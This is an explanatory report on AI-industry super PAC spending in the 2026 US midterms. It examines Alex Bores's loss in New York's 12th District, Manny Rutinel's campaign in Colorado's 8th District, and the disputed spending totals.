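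In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won in June and promised to keep working on the issue. California later enacted two more AI safety laws. These cases suggest that the warning did not stop legislators who were already committed. It may have deterred others, but there would be little evidence of bills they decided not to introduce.

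Most of the races were very different from Bores's. Leading the Future had entered nearly 30 races by late June, and Kovacevich said that AI groups usually support incumbents, who usually win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, says crypto groups follow a similar "back the winners" strategy, spreading fairly small sums across safe races to reward loyalty and improve their win rate.

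Public First interviewed candidates about AI before endorsing them. One was Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Defending Our Values spent nearly $880,000 on advertising for her. She had acted as a broker between Utah legislators and the White House on AI. She had also been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress, which probably helped her too. The network also spent $1.5 million on Carlos De La Cruz in Texas and supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom the crypto groups also backed.

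### Why the advertisements often left out AI

Advertisements from both networks often did not mention AI. The crypto industry had set the example, and Semafor's *The year tech started losing* observes that the industry doesn't use its advertisements to convince voters that crypto is important. A super PAC mainly wants its candidate to win, so it uses whatever message works in the district. Politicians can find out who paid, so they get the warning or reward whatever the advertisement is about.

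AI was seldom the most effective message. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. That gave both networks a reason to campaign on other issues. Leading the Future had a second reason, because most voters in a March NBC News poll thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

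Opposing candidates were more willing to raise the subject. Phil Lyman, Maloy's opponent in the Republican primary for Utah's 3rd District, argued that she should have disclosed the super PAC's support when she discussed AI data centres in a debate. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," Lyman said. In the neighbouring 1st District, Think Big reserved $450,000 of television time for Democrat Ben McAdams, and his rival Nate Blouin said billionaires were trying to buy the seat.

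The most expensive example was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname can't alone explain the result, but it shows why a group with AI money might prefer to advertise on other subjects.

Voters would have had trouble finding out who made Leading the Future's advertisements. The Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission against Think Big and American Mission. It alleged that they had passed over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election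 Campaign Spending*, the group suggests that the real vendors may have wanted to avoid scrutiny for working against AI regulation.

### Is pro-regulation money also company money?

Public First's opponents object that its money comes from the AI industry too. Anthropic trains frontier models, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate it. A company that pays a group to support the legislators who wrote such laws may gain influence over the next ones. It may also benefit if the law forces competitors to take precautions that the company already takes.

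Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) extends the objection to both networks. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that such a small group of donors drowns out everyone else, whichever policies the donors prefer. The report names OpenAI as a donor, which conflicts with the company's own statement. It may be treating Brockman's gifts as OpenAI's.

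Stewart answers that Public First wants what most voters want. He called regulation "an 80/20 issue", citing surveys in which 80% of voters wanted the government to put guardrails on AI even if that slowed development, and pointed out that the issue was not particularly partisan. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it doesn't answer the concern about influence, since a law's popularity doesn't make it harder for a company to shape the details.

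Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Deseret News, however, describes Anthropic's $20 million gift in February as money to elect lawmakers. If the condition covers all of Anthropic's gifts, other donors must have paid for the campaign advertisements. Even then, a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs can free other donors' money for elections.

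The content of the laws partly supports both sides of this argument. SB 53 mainly burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic wanted to shut out start-ups. But a company that already had a safety framework would find the law easier to follow than a competitor without one. Leading the Future's donors have a more direct interest, because lighter rules would save money for companies they run or have invested in.

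### How much the two sides spent

Published totals for the election cycle differ because they count different things. The lowest is $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It covers only AI super PACs' spending on federal races, not state elections or the networks' other costs. White's later article is consistent with that figure, since it gives $250 million for the crypto and AI industries together, of which $170 million was crypto's, leaving $80 million for AI.

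Bloomberg put the cost of the fight at about $110 million in a headline after the election, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Public First's figure can't all be part of the tracker's $79 million, because that would leave at most $16 million for Leading the Future and its allies, which had already spent $22 million by late June, according to figures Rogelberg took from the news site Transformer. Public First probably counts money that the tracker leaves out, such as spending by its nonprofit. If Bloomberg's total includes all of Public First's $63 million, the other side spent about $47 million, which is plausible.

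The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million is a total of donations, and the networks did not spend all of it on federal races. Leading the Future raised $140 million and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. If both figures cover the same accounts, it paid out about $120 million, more than the two networks' combined spending on House and Senate races by any of these counts. The rest would have gone to things such as state elections, staff and advocacy by Build American AI. The $79 million is the most useful total for comparing the congressional races because it covers only those races.

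### What changed after June

The networks spent most heavily in the primaries. Sledge counts $50.7 million there, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Spending then slowed. Tech Influence Watch had counted $55.5 million in federal races by mid-August (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), not much more than Transformer had counted in late June.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by 29 October. The analysis relied on independent race ratings, which usually measure competition between the parties, so a close race between two Democrats, such as Scott Wiener's, would probably have counted as safe. The safety groups' spending had surged by the autumn, as Curi (2026) reported in mid-October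 in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Leading the Future still had money left, so it must have chosen to hold back, but unpopularity may not have been the only reason. Democrats looked likely to win Congress, and a network that wanted allies in both parties had good reason to avoid the seats that would decide which party controlled it. Spending on safe seats also bought nearly certain access to the next Congress at a low price.

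In an interview with Politico in early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as a confession, but OpenAI says it did not fund the spending Altman was criticising. He was speaking a month before the general election, so he could judge only the primaries and the campaign up to then. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, reports that Altman still saw a gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation.

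## Why did Alex Bores lose the primary in New York's 12th District?

Alex Bores lost by about four percentage points to Micah Lasher, who held similar views on AI and had more experience in government and the retiring congressman's endorsement. Outside groups spent about $8 million attacking Bores and more than twice as much supporting him. There seems to have been no exit poll, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but there is little sign that Manhattan Democrats objected to the RAISE Act.

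### An open seat and two frontrunners

Jerry Nadler had served in Congress since 1992. His district runs roughly from 14th Street to 110th Street, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026), and includes wealthy neighbourhoods on both sides of Central Park. Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one. The West Side and the East Side had separate representatives until 2022, when redistricting put Nadler and Carolyn Maloney in the same primary, which Nadler won. Fortune (2026) reported that the two endorsed competing candidates in 2026.

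Eight Democrats ran for the seat. In the State Assembly, Lasher represented the West Side and Bores the East Side. Lasher had been an aide to Nadler and to former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and Governor Kathy Hochul's first director of policy. All three endorsed him, Nadler on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026).

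Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked for four years at Palantir, a data company with long ties to defence and intelligence agencies. He presented himself as a fresher face who had stood up to powerful interests. He proposed federal AI regulation and an "AI Dividend" that would pay Americans who lost their jobs to AI, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*.

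The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, who had a large following on social media, and George Conway, a Republican lawyer who became a critic of President Trump and campaigned on impeaching him. Mayor Zohran Mamdani lives in the district but did not endorse anyone.

### What the advertisements said

In *The Nation* a week before the vote, Bores (2026) recalled being told by phone on 16 November that an AI super PAC had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the group, Leading the Future, raised the figure to at least $10 million. Its Democratic super PAC, Think Big, spent nearly $120,000 on a first advertisement in December and $326,000 on a second in January, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

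In the second advertisement, which was about immigration, Think Big accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was a Palantir customer. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes the narrator of one advertisement as saying that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". The accusation was potentially very damaging in a Democratic primary. Federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher travelled there to protest the same weekend that Bores's campaign was trying to get the advertisement off the air.

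Bores's lawyers sent Think Big and the television stations a letter calling the ad's statements "false and defamatory" and demanding that they stop showing it. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract that he did work on. His campaign added that software he had helped patent analysed big banks' loan records for the Justice Department. He also supported abolishing ICE.

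City & State had established that Palantir held an ICE contract while Bores worked there, a much weaker claim than the one in the advertisement. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto responded by demanding that Bores disclose whether ICE had used the products he worked on. Think Big had already told viewers that ICE had used them, so the demand suggests that the group lacked direct proof. Bores says he left Palantir over its work for ICE, but the controversy had begun well before he left.

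Bores could also easily reply by accusing Leading the Future of hypocrisy, because Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Trump supporter, had donated to its network. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale's money had gone to the network's Republican super PAC, not to Think Big.

By June the attacks also targeted Bores's supporters. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break of a televised debate were about him. The first, paid for by Think Big, described Bores as "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him. In one, a robotic voice speaking as the super PAC said that "Trump's megadonors" had paid for it and that its purpose was to destroy Bores. The other presented him as a champion of the working class.

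Several of Bores's rivals repeated the charge that he was a tool of Anthropic. Schlossberg told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to an Associated Press article in Newsday (2026). Bores answered that the contest was "one ideology versus another". Donations from AI company employees partly support his answer. By early June, Anthropic's staff had given his campaign $186,000, but OpenAI's staff had also given $57,500 and Google's $73,800, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*.

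### How much each side spent

Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tracker based on federal filings, puts the group Think Big's final spending against Bores at $8.16 million. He was the only candidate the group opposed, and it spent nearly six times as much on him as on any other candidate.

Estimates of the spending in his favour range from $11 million to $19 million, mainly because they count different groups. West Side Spirit's figure of about $11 million and NOTUS's of roughly $13 million both count only Public First, and the lower one may leave out reports filed in the last days. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally of around $18 million, which also counts a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor. Rogelberg gives $19 million for all the AI safety super PACs.

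| Group and main funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | About $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For Bores | About $3.5 million pledged |
| Dream NYC (chiefly an Anthropic employee) | For Bores | About $1.8 million by mid-June |
| Stand for New York (Michael Bloomberg) | For Lasher | $10 million raised |
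| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | $2 million by mid-June |

The three groups that supported Bores spent a little over $18 million in total, so the higher estimates are correct for all the outside help he received. The Dream NYC figure comes from payments listed on the Campaign Finance Dashboard (2026), an unofficial site that uses federal data, and Transformer's *Dream NYC* (2026) lists the group's donors. Sledge's lower total of $21.3 million for and against Bores also fits the table, because Think Big and Public First together spent almost exactly that amount.

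Lasher also had a wealthy backer. Stand for New York PAC (2026) reported receiving $10 million by 3 June, and West Side Spirit names Bloomberg as the PAC's only funder. The PAC had spent $8.5 million of that by 10 June. Nuestro PAC spent $2 million attacking Lasher, according to Campaign Finance Dashboard's *Micah Charles Lasher* (2026).

Together these sums are close to the total of more than $39 million that Campbell and Wuthmann took from federal records in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (2026). *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, ranked the contest as the second most expensive House primary on record.

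Outside groups spent roughly $18 million to promote Bores, about as much as the $8 million spent against him and Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher combined. It would therefore be misleading to say that AI money overwhelmed him.

The help came late, however. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported spending $3.9 million for Bores by 9 June, when Think Big (2026) had spent nearly $6.5 million against him. In the last two weeks of the campaign, Public First spent about another $9 million and Think Big spent $1.7 million. Early voting began on 13 June, so some people probably voted before they saw much of Public First's advertising.

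### Did the attacks make Bores better known?

Nathan Calvin of Encode claimed that the attacks had helped Bores, a claim Bores's own campaign had made from the beginning. In November, Bores thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation, and in January City & State reported that his campaign still considered the attention a net benefit.

His support grew, but the polls can't show how much the attacks contributed. Axios did not identify the poll behind Calvin's single-digit figure. In March both AI networks gave polls of the race to the news site Transformer, and each network's poll suggested that its own advertisements were working. The results differed so much that Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* found it very unclear whether the spending had any effect.

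An independent poll in mid-May found a close race. Emerson College Polling (2026) surveyed 425 likely primary voters and found Lasher at 22%, Bores at 20%, Schlossberg at 11% and Conway at 10%, with 32% undecided. The margin of error was 4.8 points, so either Lasher or Bores could have been ahead.

On 23 June, Lasher won 39% of the vote and Bores 35%. Schlossberg took 11%, the public health specialist Nina Schwalbe 7% and Conway 6%. Lasher had gained 17 points since the May poll and Bores 15. Bores therefore won over many undecided voters in the weeks when his supporters spent most, but Lasher won over at least as many. The late advertising may have prevented a larger defeat, but these figures don't show that it closed the gap.

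The evidence that the attacks brought Bores money is better. Larsen said his decision to get involved "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who wanted AI regulation. Public First's founders created the network to counter Leading the Future, so much of its $13 million might not have gone to Bores if Think Big had ignored him. The conflict also brought national coverage to Bores, a state legislator whom few people outside Manhattan would otherwise have known.

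Bores would probably have gained some support anyway. He already represented part of the district, and most candidates for an open seat start with low support because voters haven't yet paid attention. The attacks could also have hurt him among people who believed the Palantir advertisement or disliked the amount of AI money in the race. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances. The attacks very likely made him better known, but nobody has produced the evidence needed to support Calvin's stronger claim that they almost got him elected.

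### Why the loss is a poor test of the RAISE Act

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so voting for him did not mean opposing the law. He also supported a moratorium on building data centres, which went well beyond the law. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. According to Rogelberg, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

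Schlossberg criticised the law as "watered down". The three leading candidates, who together won about 85% of the vote, had all either sponsored the RAISE Act or suggested that it was too weak, so a Democrat who thought it went too far had no obvious candidate to support.

Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the amended version, according to the Associated Press, and still called Bores's views extreme. It endorsed none of his opponents. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, noted that the industry did not attack Lasher in the same way, although he had co-sponsored the law. The difference was that Bores had led the effort to pass it.

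The primary was a somewhat better test of whether a candidate could make AI his main issue when his chief opponent largely agreed with him on it. Between 27 May and 1 June, the Siena Research Institute polled 416 Democrats aged 50 or over in the district for AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. Asked which of eleven issues mattered most to their vote, 49% chose threats to democracy. Prices and the cost of living came second with 9%.

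AI was not on the list, so the poll can't show how many people would have chosen it. But nearly everyone chose another issue as the most important, and almost half chose the one most closely tied to opposing Trump. This may be why one commercial for Bores called the super PAC's donors "Trump's megadonors", which turned an argument about AI regulation into one about the president. Lasher could make the case against Trump more directly, and said on election night that he wanted Democrats to become "the opposition party" they needed to be.

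### What else could explain the result

Nadler's endorsement of Lasher is an obvious explanation, since Nadler had served for more than three decades and Lasher had worked for him. But similar endorsements failed elsewhere in New York City that night. In the 7th District, retiring congresswoman Nydia Velázquez backed Antonio Reynoso, who lost to Claire Valdez. Two sitting congressmen, Dan Goldman and Adriano Espaillat, also lost their primaries.

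Mamdani had endorsed the winners of those three races and stayed out of the 12th. Bores may have suffered from having no comparably popular politician to counter Nadler and Hochul, though Mamdani was also less popular in the 12th. Emerson found that 66% of Democratic primary voters there approved of the mayor, against 78% in the 7th and 79% in the 10th. Michael Lange, a New York elections analyst quoted in The Nation (2026), called the race "a test of the endurance of local institutions", and they did endure, at least where Mamdani did not challenge them.

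Local loyalty could have mattered as much. A week before the vote, West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12's Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) noted that the West Side had won recent Manhattan contests against the East Side, but cautioned that the crowded field might break the pattern. On election day, Saltonstall's headline for *Scenes From an UWS Election Day* (2026) included a call to "Keep the Seat With a West Side Candidate". City & State listed the West Side first among the night's winners.

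Precinct results would show whether the vote divided at Central Park, but the main news reports gave only totals for the whole district. *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races* (Lange, 2026) gave a block-by-block forecast on the eve of the election, but a forecast can't be used to explain how people voted.

The polls give some clues about which voters favoured Lasher. In Emerson's survey, women preferred him to Bores by 24% to 15%, while men preferred Bores by 27% to 19%. Siena found Lasher ahead by 32% to 21% among Democrats aged 50 or over. That lead was much larger than his final margin, so Bores either did better among younger people or gained ground in June. But Emerson found that both men had support across age groups, though its samples of each group were small.

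Lasher's experience may have appealed to voters who wanted an effective opponent of Trump. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that he presented himself as the most experienced candidate and a policy wonk. Tara Innes, a volunteer for his campaign, told Campbell and Wuthmann that he was "realistic and pragmatic" and the most knowledgeable on policy. She was not a typical voter, but her reasons match his campaign's message. Israel probably mattered less than in some other New York primaries, because Bores and Lasher differed little on it.

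Some voters may have been uneasy about the AI companies' involvement. Bores's opponents clearly thought so, since they repeated the charge that he was a pawn in a corporate battle. But Lasher also benefited from millions of dollars in outside spending, all of it from the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, so voters who disliked big donors in general had reason to reject both men. Outside money would have hurt Bores more than Lasher only if voters particularly objected to AI money or heard much less about Bloomberg's.

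Bores lost by four points, so any of these factors could have changed the result. The smaller candidates, who together took about a quarter of the vote, could also have changed it. New York does not use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries, so nobody knows whether their supporters would have preferred Lasher or Bores. Still, Lasher's establishment support and local base are better explanations than hostility to AI regulation, because the two candidates really did differ in those respects.

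### How the two networks and Bores read the result

NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election and a disappointment for Public First. Vlasto did not publicly celebrate. Calvin took this as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the defeat, but it also had reason for restraint because, after it had spent $8 million, the likely next member of Congress was a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act who had just criticised both AI companies from the stage.

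Before the primary, Brad Carson of Public First said that he wanted Bores to win but that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too", and concluded, "We win either way." This is true of the policy, but it makes his network's spending harder to justify. If Lasher was nearly as good, Public First spent about $13 million for a small difference in how the district's member would vote. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg, more convincingly, that the aim was to claim credit for electing "a vocal AI regulation champion". He thought that neither network had got what it wanted.

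Bores conceded shortly after 10 p.m. at a hotel near Gramercy Park. When someone booed Lasher's name, Bores stopped them and called Lasher a dedicated public servant. He told supporters, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," then accused "a handful of oligarchs" of trying to make an example of him. In a written statement, he said they had spent over $10 million. Leading the Future had threatened to spend that much, but filings show about $8.2 million in spending.

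His statement was also more optimistic than his article in *The Nation* the week before, which warned that if attack advertisements could defeat him, "a chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office. After losing, he said that "the example set here was not the one the AI oligarchs intended" and that people had shown how ready they were to push back. Other legislators could reasonably draw either lesson. Lasher supported the RAISE Act and still won, but Bores, who led the bill, faced seven months of attacks and needed some $18 million from other people to come second.

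## How did Manny Rutinel win Colorado's 8th District?

Manny Rutinel easily won a Democratic primary that was mostly about immigration, Medicaid and Latino representation. He then beat a Republican incumbent in a year when Democrats gained ground across Colorado. Technology donors helped pay for the campaign to nominate him, but the candidates rarely discussed AI, and the Colorado AI Act seems to have played very little part in either race.

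### A district that either party could win

Colorado gained an eighth House seat after the 2020 census. The new district runs northeast from Denver's suburbs to Greeley, the centre of the state's farm country. About 40% of its residents are Latino, the largest share of any Colorado district. The Colorado Sun (2026) notes that only Latinos have represented it: first Yadira Caraveo, a Democrat, and then Gabe Evans, a Republican whose maternal grandparents were Mexican immigrants.

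Caraveo narrowly won the seat in 2022, by 48.4% to 47.7%, and Evans beat her in 2024 by 49.0% to 48.2%, according to Ballotpedia's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in the Democratic primary* (2026). Evans won by fewer than 2,500 votes. About 44% of the district's voters belong to no party, so neither party can win with its own members alone.

The local economy made this a difficult seat for Rutinel, an environmentalist who had spent years criticising the oil and livestock industries. The district is a major oil producer and has the state's main refinery. Its ranches and other animal farms generated roughly $1.2 billion in 2022, according to *Colorado Dem Manny Rutinel Flip Flops on Meat and Oil* (Barton, 2026), an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*.

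### The primary against Shannon Bird

A Democratic committee appointed Rutinel to a vacant seat in the state House in October 2023, and he helped sponsor the Colorado AI Act in his first full session. Before joining the House, he had been an economist for the Army Corps of Engineers and an environmental lawyer. He entered the race for Congress in January 2025, and Caraveo, who had been well ahead in an early poll, dropped out that September.

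By the end of May 2026, Rutinel's only active opponent was Shannon Bird, a state representative from Westminster who had resigned in January to campaign. A third candidate, Evan Munsing, withdrew on 27 May, too late to take his name off the ballot.

Bird, who had lived in the area for nearly 25 years, presented herself as a pragmatist who could win over moderates. Rutinel ran as the more progressive candidate, according to Axios' *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in closely watched 8th District race*. The two agreed on most policies. At a forum in Greeley on 28 May, reported by The Colorado Sun (2026), both supported higher taxes on high earners, a higher minimum wage and tighter rules for immigration agents, and opposed a federal ban on fracking.

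Rutinel therefore campaigned largely on who should represent the district and on Bird's record. He asked her why the most heavily Hispanic district in Colorado should not have a Latino representative. He also attacked her for a 2025 committee vote against his bill to limit state and local cooperation with ICE, the federal immigration agency. One of his ads accused her of letting ICE "raid our schools and hospitals". Bird replied that she had objected to a provision that could have fined state employees personally for sharing information. She had voted against adding new limits, which the ad described in the harshest possible terms.

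Bird mainly attacked Rutinel over health care. She and a super PAC supporting her ran television advertisements criticising him for voting for a state budget that cut Medicaid. All but one of the legislature's Democrats had voted for the same budget. When asked at the forum what she would have done instead, Bird said she would have drawn more from the state's reserves, which legislators had already reduced.

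The race was still close in April, when a poll for Bird's campaign and another for Latino Victory, which supported Rutinel, each showed Bird ahead by one point. By mid-June, a poll by Latino Victory's pollster showed Rutinel leading 44% to 31%. Bird conceded half an hour after the polls closed on 30 June. In the final count, Rutinel won 62.8% of the vote to Bird's 32.5%, and Munsing took the rest.

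Bird won almost the same share of the vote as in Latino Victory's April poll, which suggests that nearly all the undecided voters chose Rutinel. His supporters' advertising probably helped, but his message on immigration and the mood among Democrats may have too. On the same night in Denver, a democratic socialist unseated Diana DeGette, the state's longest-serving member of Congress. Some of Bird's supporters told Colorado Public Radio (2026) that the party's move to the left had made them feel "politically homeless".

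### How Bird and Rutinel differed on AI

AI was one of the few subjects on which Rutinel and Bird had clearly disagreed as legislators. Bird opposed the 2024 bill that became the Colorado AI Act, saying that it went too far and would stifle innovation, according to Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary*. The state House passed the bill 41 to 22 when Republicans held only 19 seats, so at least three Democrats voted against it. Axios does not give the roll call, but Bird was probably one of them.

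The disagreement mattered less by the time people voted. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with a much lighter one, partly because of objections like Bird's. Rutinel voted for the replacement, but Bird had already left the legislature. Neither seems to have used the dispute much in the campaign, though she could have claimed that events had proved her right and he could have claimed credit for making Colorado act first.

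The Colorado Sun (2026) asked both candidates whether Congress should pass a law regulating AI. Bird called the technology "an incredible force for human advancement" and said that it must not hurt children, violate privacy or threaten jobs, but she did not say what Congress should do to prevent this. Rutinel pointed to the laws he had passed and co-sponsored. He did not mention that the best known of them would never take effect, although the governor had signed its replacement two weeks before the newspaper published his answer.

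### Who paid for Rutinel's outside help

Outside groups with ties to the technology industry spent $5.5 million on television advertising for Rutinel and against Bird, according to Axios. Tech Influence Watch, Molly White's tracker, counted $976,940 from AI-focused PACs. The figures can both be right because most of the advertising came from Latino political committees that work on many issues.

| Group | Known source of money | Spending in the primary | Counted as AI-focused? |
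|---|---|---|---|
| Latino Victory Fund | Axios names no technology donor | $2 million | No |
| Latino Victory Project | Does not report its donors | $1 million | No |
| Somos PAC | $2 million from Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $1.3 million | No |
| Nuestro PAC | Includes money from Somos PAC | $315,000, against Bird | No |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen only | $977,000 | Yes |

Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who also paid for advertising for Alex Bores, supports AI regulation. His group accounts for all of the lower figure. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife gave to Somos PAC through a related nonprofit.

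Axios reports that technology executives were behind "much of the money". Even if the Schmidts supplied every dollar that Somos and Nuestro spent in the district, the Schmidts and Larsen together would have paid for about $2.6 million of the advertising, a little under half. The other $3 million came from Latino Victory's two groups, and the Colorado Sun describes it simply as help from groups working to elect Latinos.

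It's also unclear how much of the money was given because of AI. Larsen's support for Bores makes his motive fairly clear, but the Schmidts gave to a Latino organisation and Axios quotes no explanation from them. Latino groups had an obvious reason unrelated to AI to support Rutinel, since the district has so many Latino residents.

Still, there is some reason to suspect that AI influenced the Latino committees' spending. Somos PAC had never endorsed anyone in a primary before. Nuestro PAC also spent $2 million in Manhattan against Micah Lasher, Bores's main opponent, in a race that had little to do with Latino representation, so the group attacked the rivals of two legislators known for AI laws. This could be a coincidence, and only fuller disclosure of Nuestro PAC's donors would settle the matter.

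Of the $5.5 million, AI-focused groups spent nearly $1 million, identifiable technology donors may have paid for up to $2.6 million, and the rest came from organisations whose donors or motives are unknown. The records therefore don't support calling the whole sum "AI money".

Direct gifts to Rutinel's campaign raise a similar problem. Axios, citing a tracking website, reports that employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave him $265,000. Tech Influence Watch lists only $18,000 in direct contributions for the whole district. It counts gifts from AI companies and "associated individuals", whom it elsewhere describes as executives. It therefore probably leaves out most ordinary employees. Even the larger sum was only about 6% of the $4.1 million Rutinel's campaign had raised by 10 June.

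Rutinel and his allies had roughly two and a half times as much money as Bird and hers. Bird's campaign raised about $2.2 million, and groups that work to elect women or protect abortion rights spent about $1.7 million to help her. Most of the $1.7 million paid for attacks on Rutinel by Women Vote, the super PAC of Emily's List, which supports Democratic women.

Larsen's group supplied about a tenth of the money on Rutinel's side. Rutinel would have had a large financial advantage without it, so it is unlikely to have decided a primary he won by 30 points. The Latino groups' contribution was much larger and may have mattered more, particularly since the polls had been level in April.

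Bird made the donations an issue, telling Axios, "Our district isn't for sale." Rutinel's campaign did not answer the outlet's questions about them. On primary night, he told supporters that he had never accepted corporate PAC money and wanted to get "dark money" out of politics (Toomer, 2026, *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary in Colorado’s 8th Congressional District*). The AI companies' employees who donated to him gave as individuals, which is compatible with his claim about PAC money. But a group that does not disclose its donors had just spent $1 million independently to help him.

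The two large AI networks appear to have stayed out of this contest. Tech Influence Watch lists Larsen's group as the only AI-focused PAC active in any Colorado race, though its count predates the November election and would miss later spending. Leading the Future had attacked Bores even though his main opponent also supported the RAISE Act. In Colorado, it could have supported a Democrat who had opposed her state's AI law. The legislature was already weakening that law, which made Rutinel a less useful target, but the network's reasons for staying out are unclear.

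### Gabe Evans's record on AI

Evans, an Army veteran and former police officer, sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which in May 2025 added the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the Republican budget bill. He voted for the bill on the House floor while it still contained the ban. If the ban had become law, it would have blocked the Colorado AI Act before the act took effect.

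That vote is weak evidence of what Evans thought about AI, because the bill was mainly about taxes and spending and nearly every House Republican voted for it. Evans seems to have said little in public about the ban.

Evans's own work on AI focused on jobs and electricity. In July 2025, a month after the Senate removed the ban, he toured a community college in the district with a senior Labor Department official to promote local AI jobs. *Rep. Evans and Deputy Secretary of Labor Highlight CO-08's AI Workforce Innovation* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2025) reported that AI job postings in Colorado had grown by 66.5% in a year.

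He also promoted the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bipartisan bill about the cost of supplying power to data centres. It would set standards for states and their utility regulators to consider when they connect very large customers to the grid. Rep. Gabe Evans's office said the bill would help make technology companies, rather than households, pay for the power plants and transmission lines the companies need. States would only have to consider the standards, so the bill's effect would depend on each state's regulators.

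Rutinel held a similar view. He told The Colorado Sun that data centres needed safeguards to protect public lands and water and to prevent higher electricity prices. He and Evans could have argued over how strict the rules should be, but both wanted to protect customers from higher bills. They differed more on whether states should regulate AI itself. Rutinel had helped pass a state AI law, while Evans had voted for a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws.

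Rutinel does not seem to have used this contrast much. He did attack the budget bill, but for cutting Medicaid and food aid and giving tax breaks to "billionaire donors". Those cuts directly affected many families in the district. The ban on state AI laws never took effect, and to explain it he would also have had to explain a Colorado law that had not taken effect.

### The general election

Republicans wanted to run against Rutinel's past as an activist. Joe Gruters, the chairman of the Republican National Committee, called him a "lifelong vegan and Green New Deal activist" on primary night. Rutinel said he was no longer a vegan. The Republicans' House campaign committee called him a "radical liberal".

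Rutinel had said and written things that his opponents could use against him. At an animal law conference in October 2024, three months before he entered the race, he said that his "whole job" at the environmental group Earthjustice had been to sue large meat companies. He had also co-written an article proposing to pay meat producers to grow plants instead, and as a student he wrote blog posts in favour of socialism. Barton reports that Rutinel called himself a "friend" of ranchers during the campaign and that his spokesman said he was "not a vegan or a socialist".

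Rutinel's positions on oil were a similar problem. He had supported a ban on fracking but dropped it during the primary, along with Medicare for All and the cancellation of all student debt. But in May he told The Colorado Sun that he would support a moratorium on new oil and gas leases on federal land. Bird had warned that Republicans were eager to face him because they thought he would be easy to beat. Erin Covey of the Cook Political Report also thought his past criticism of meat and dairy gave Republicans "a strong line of attack".

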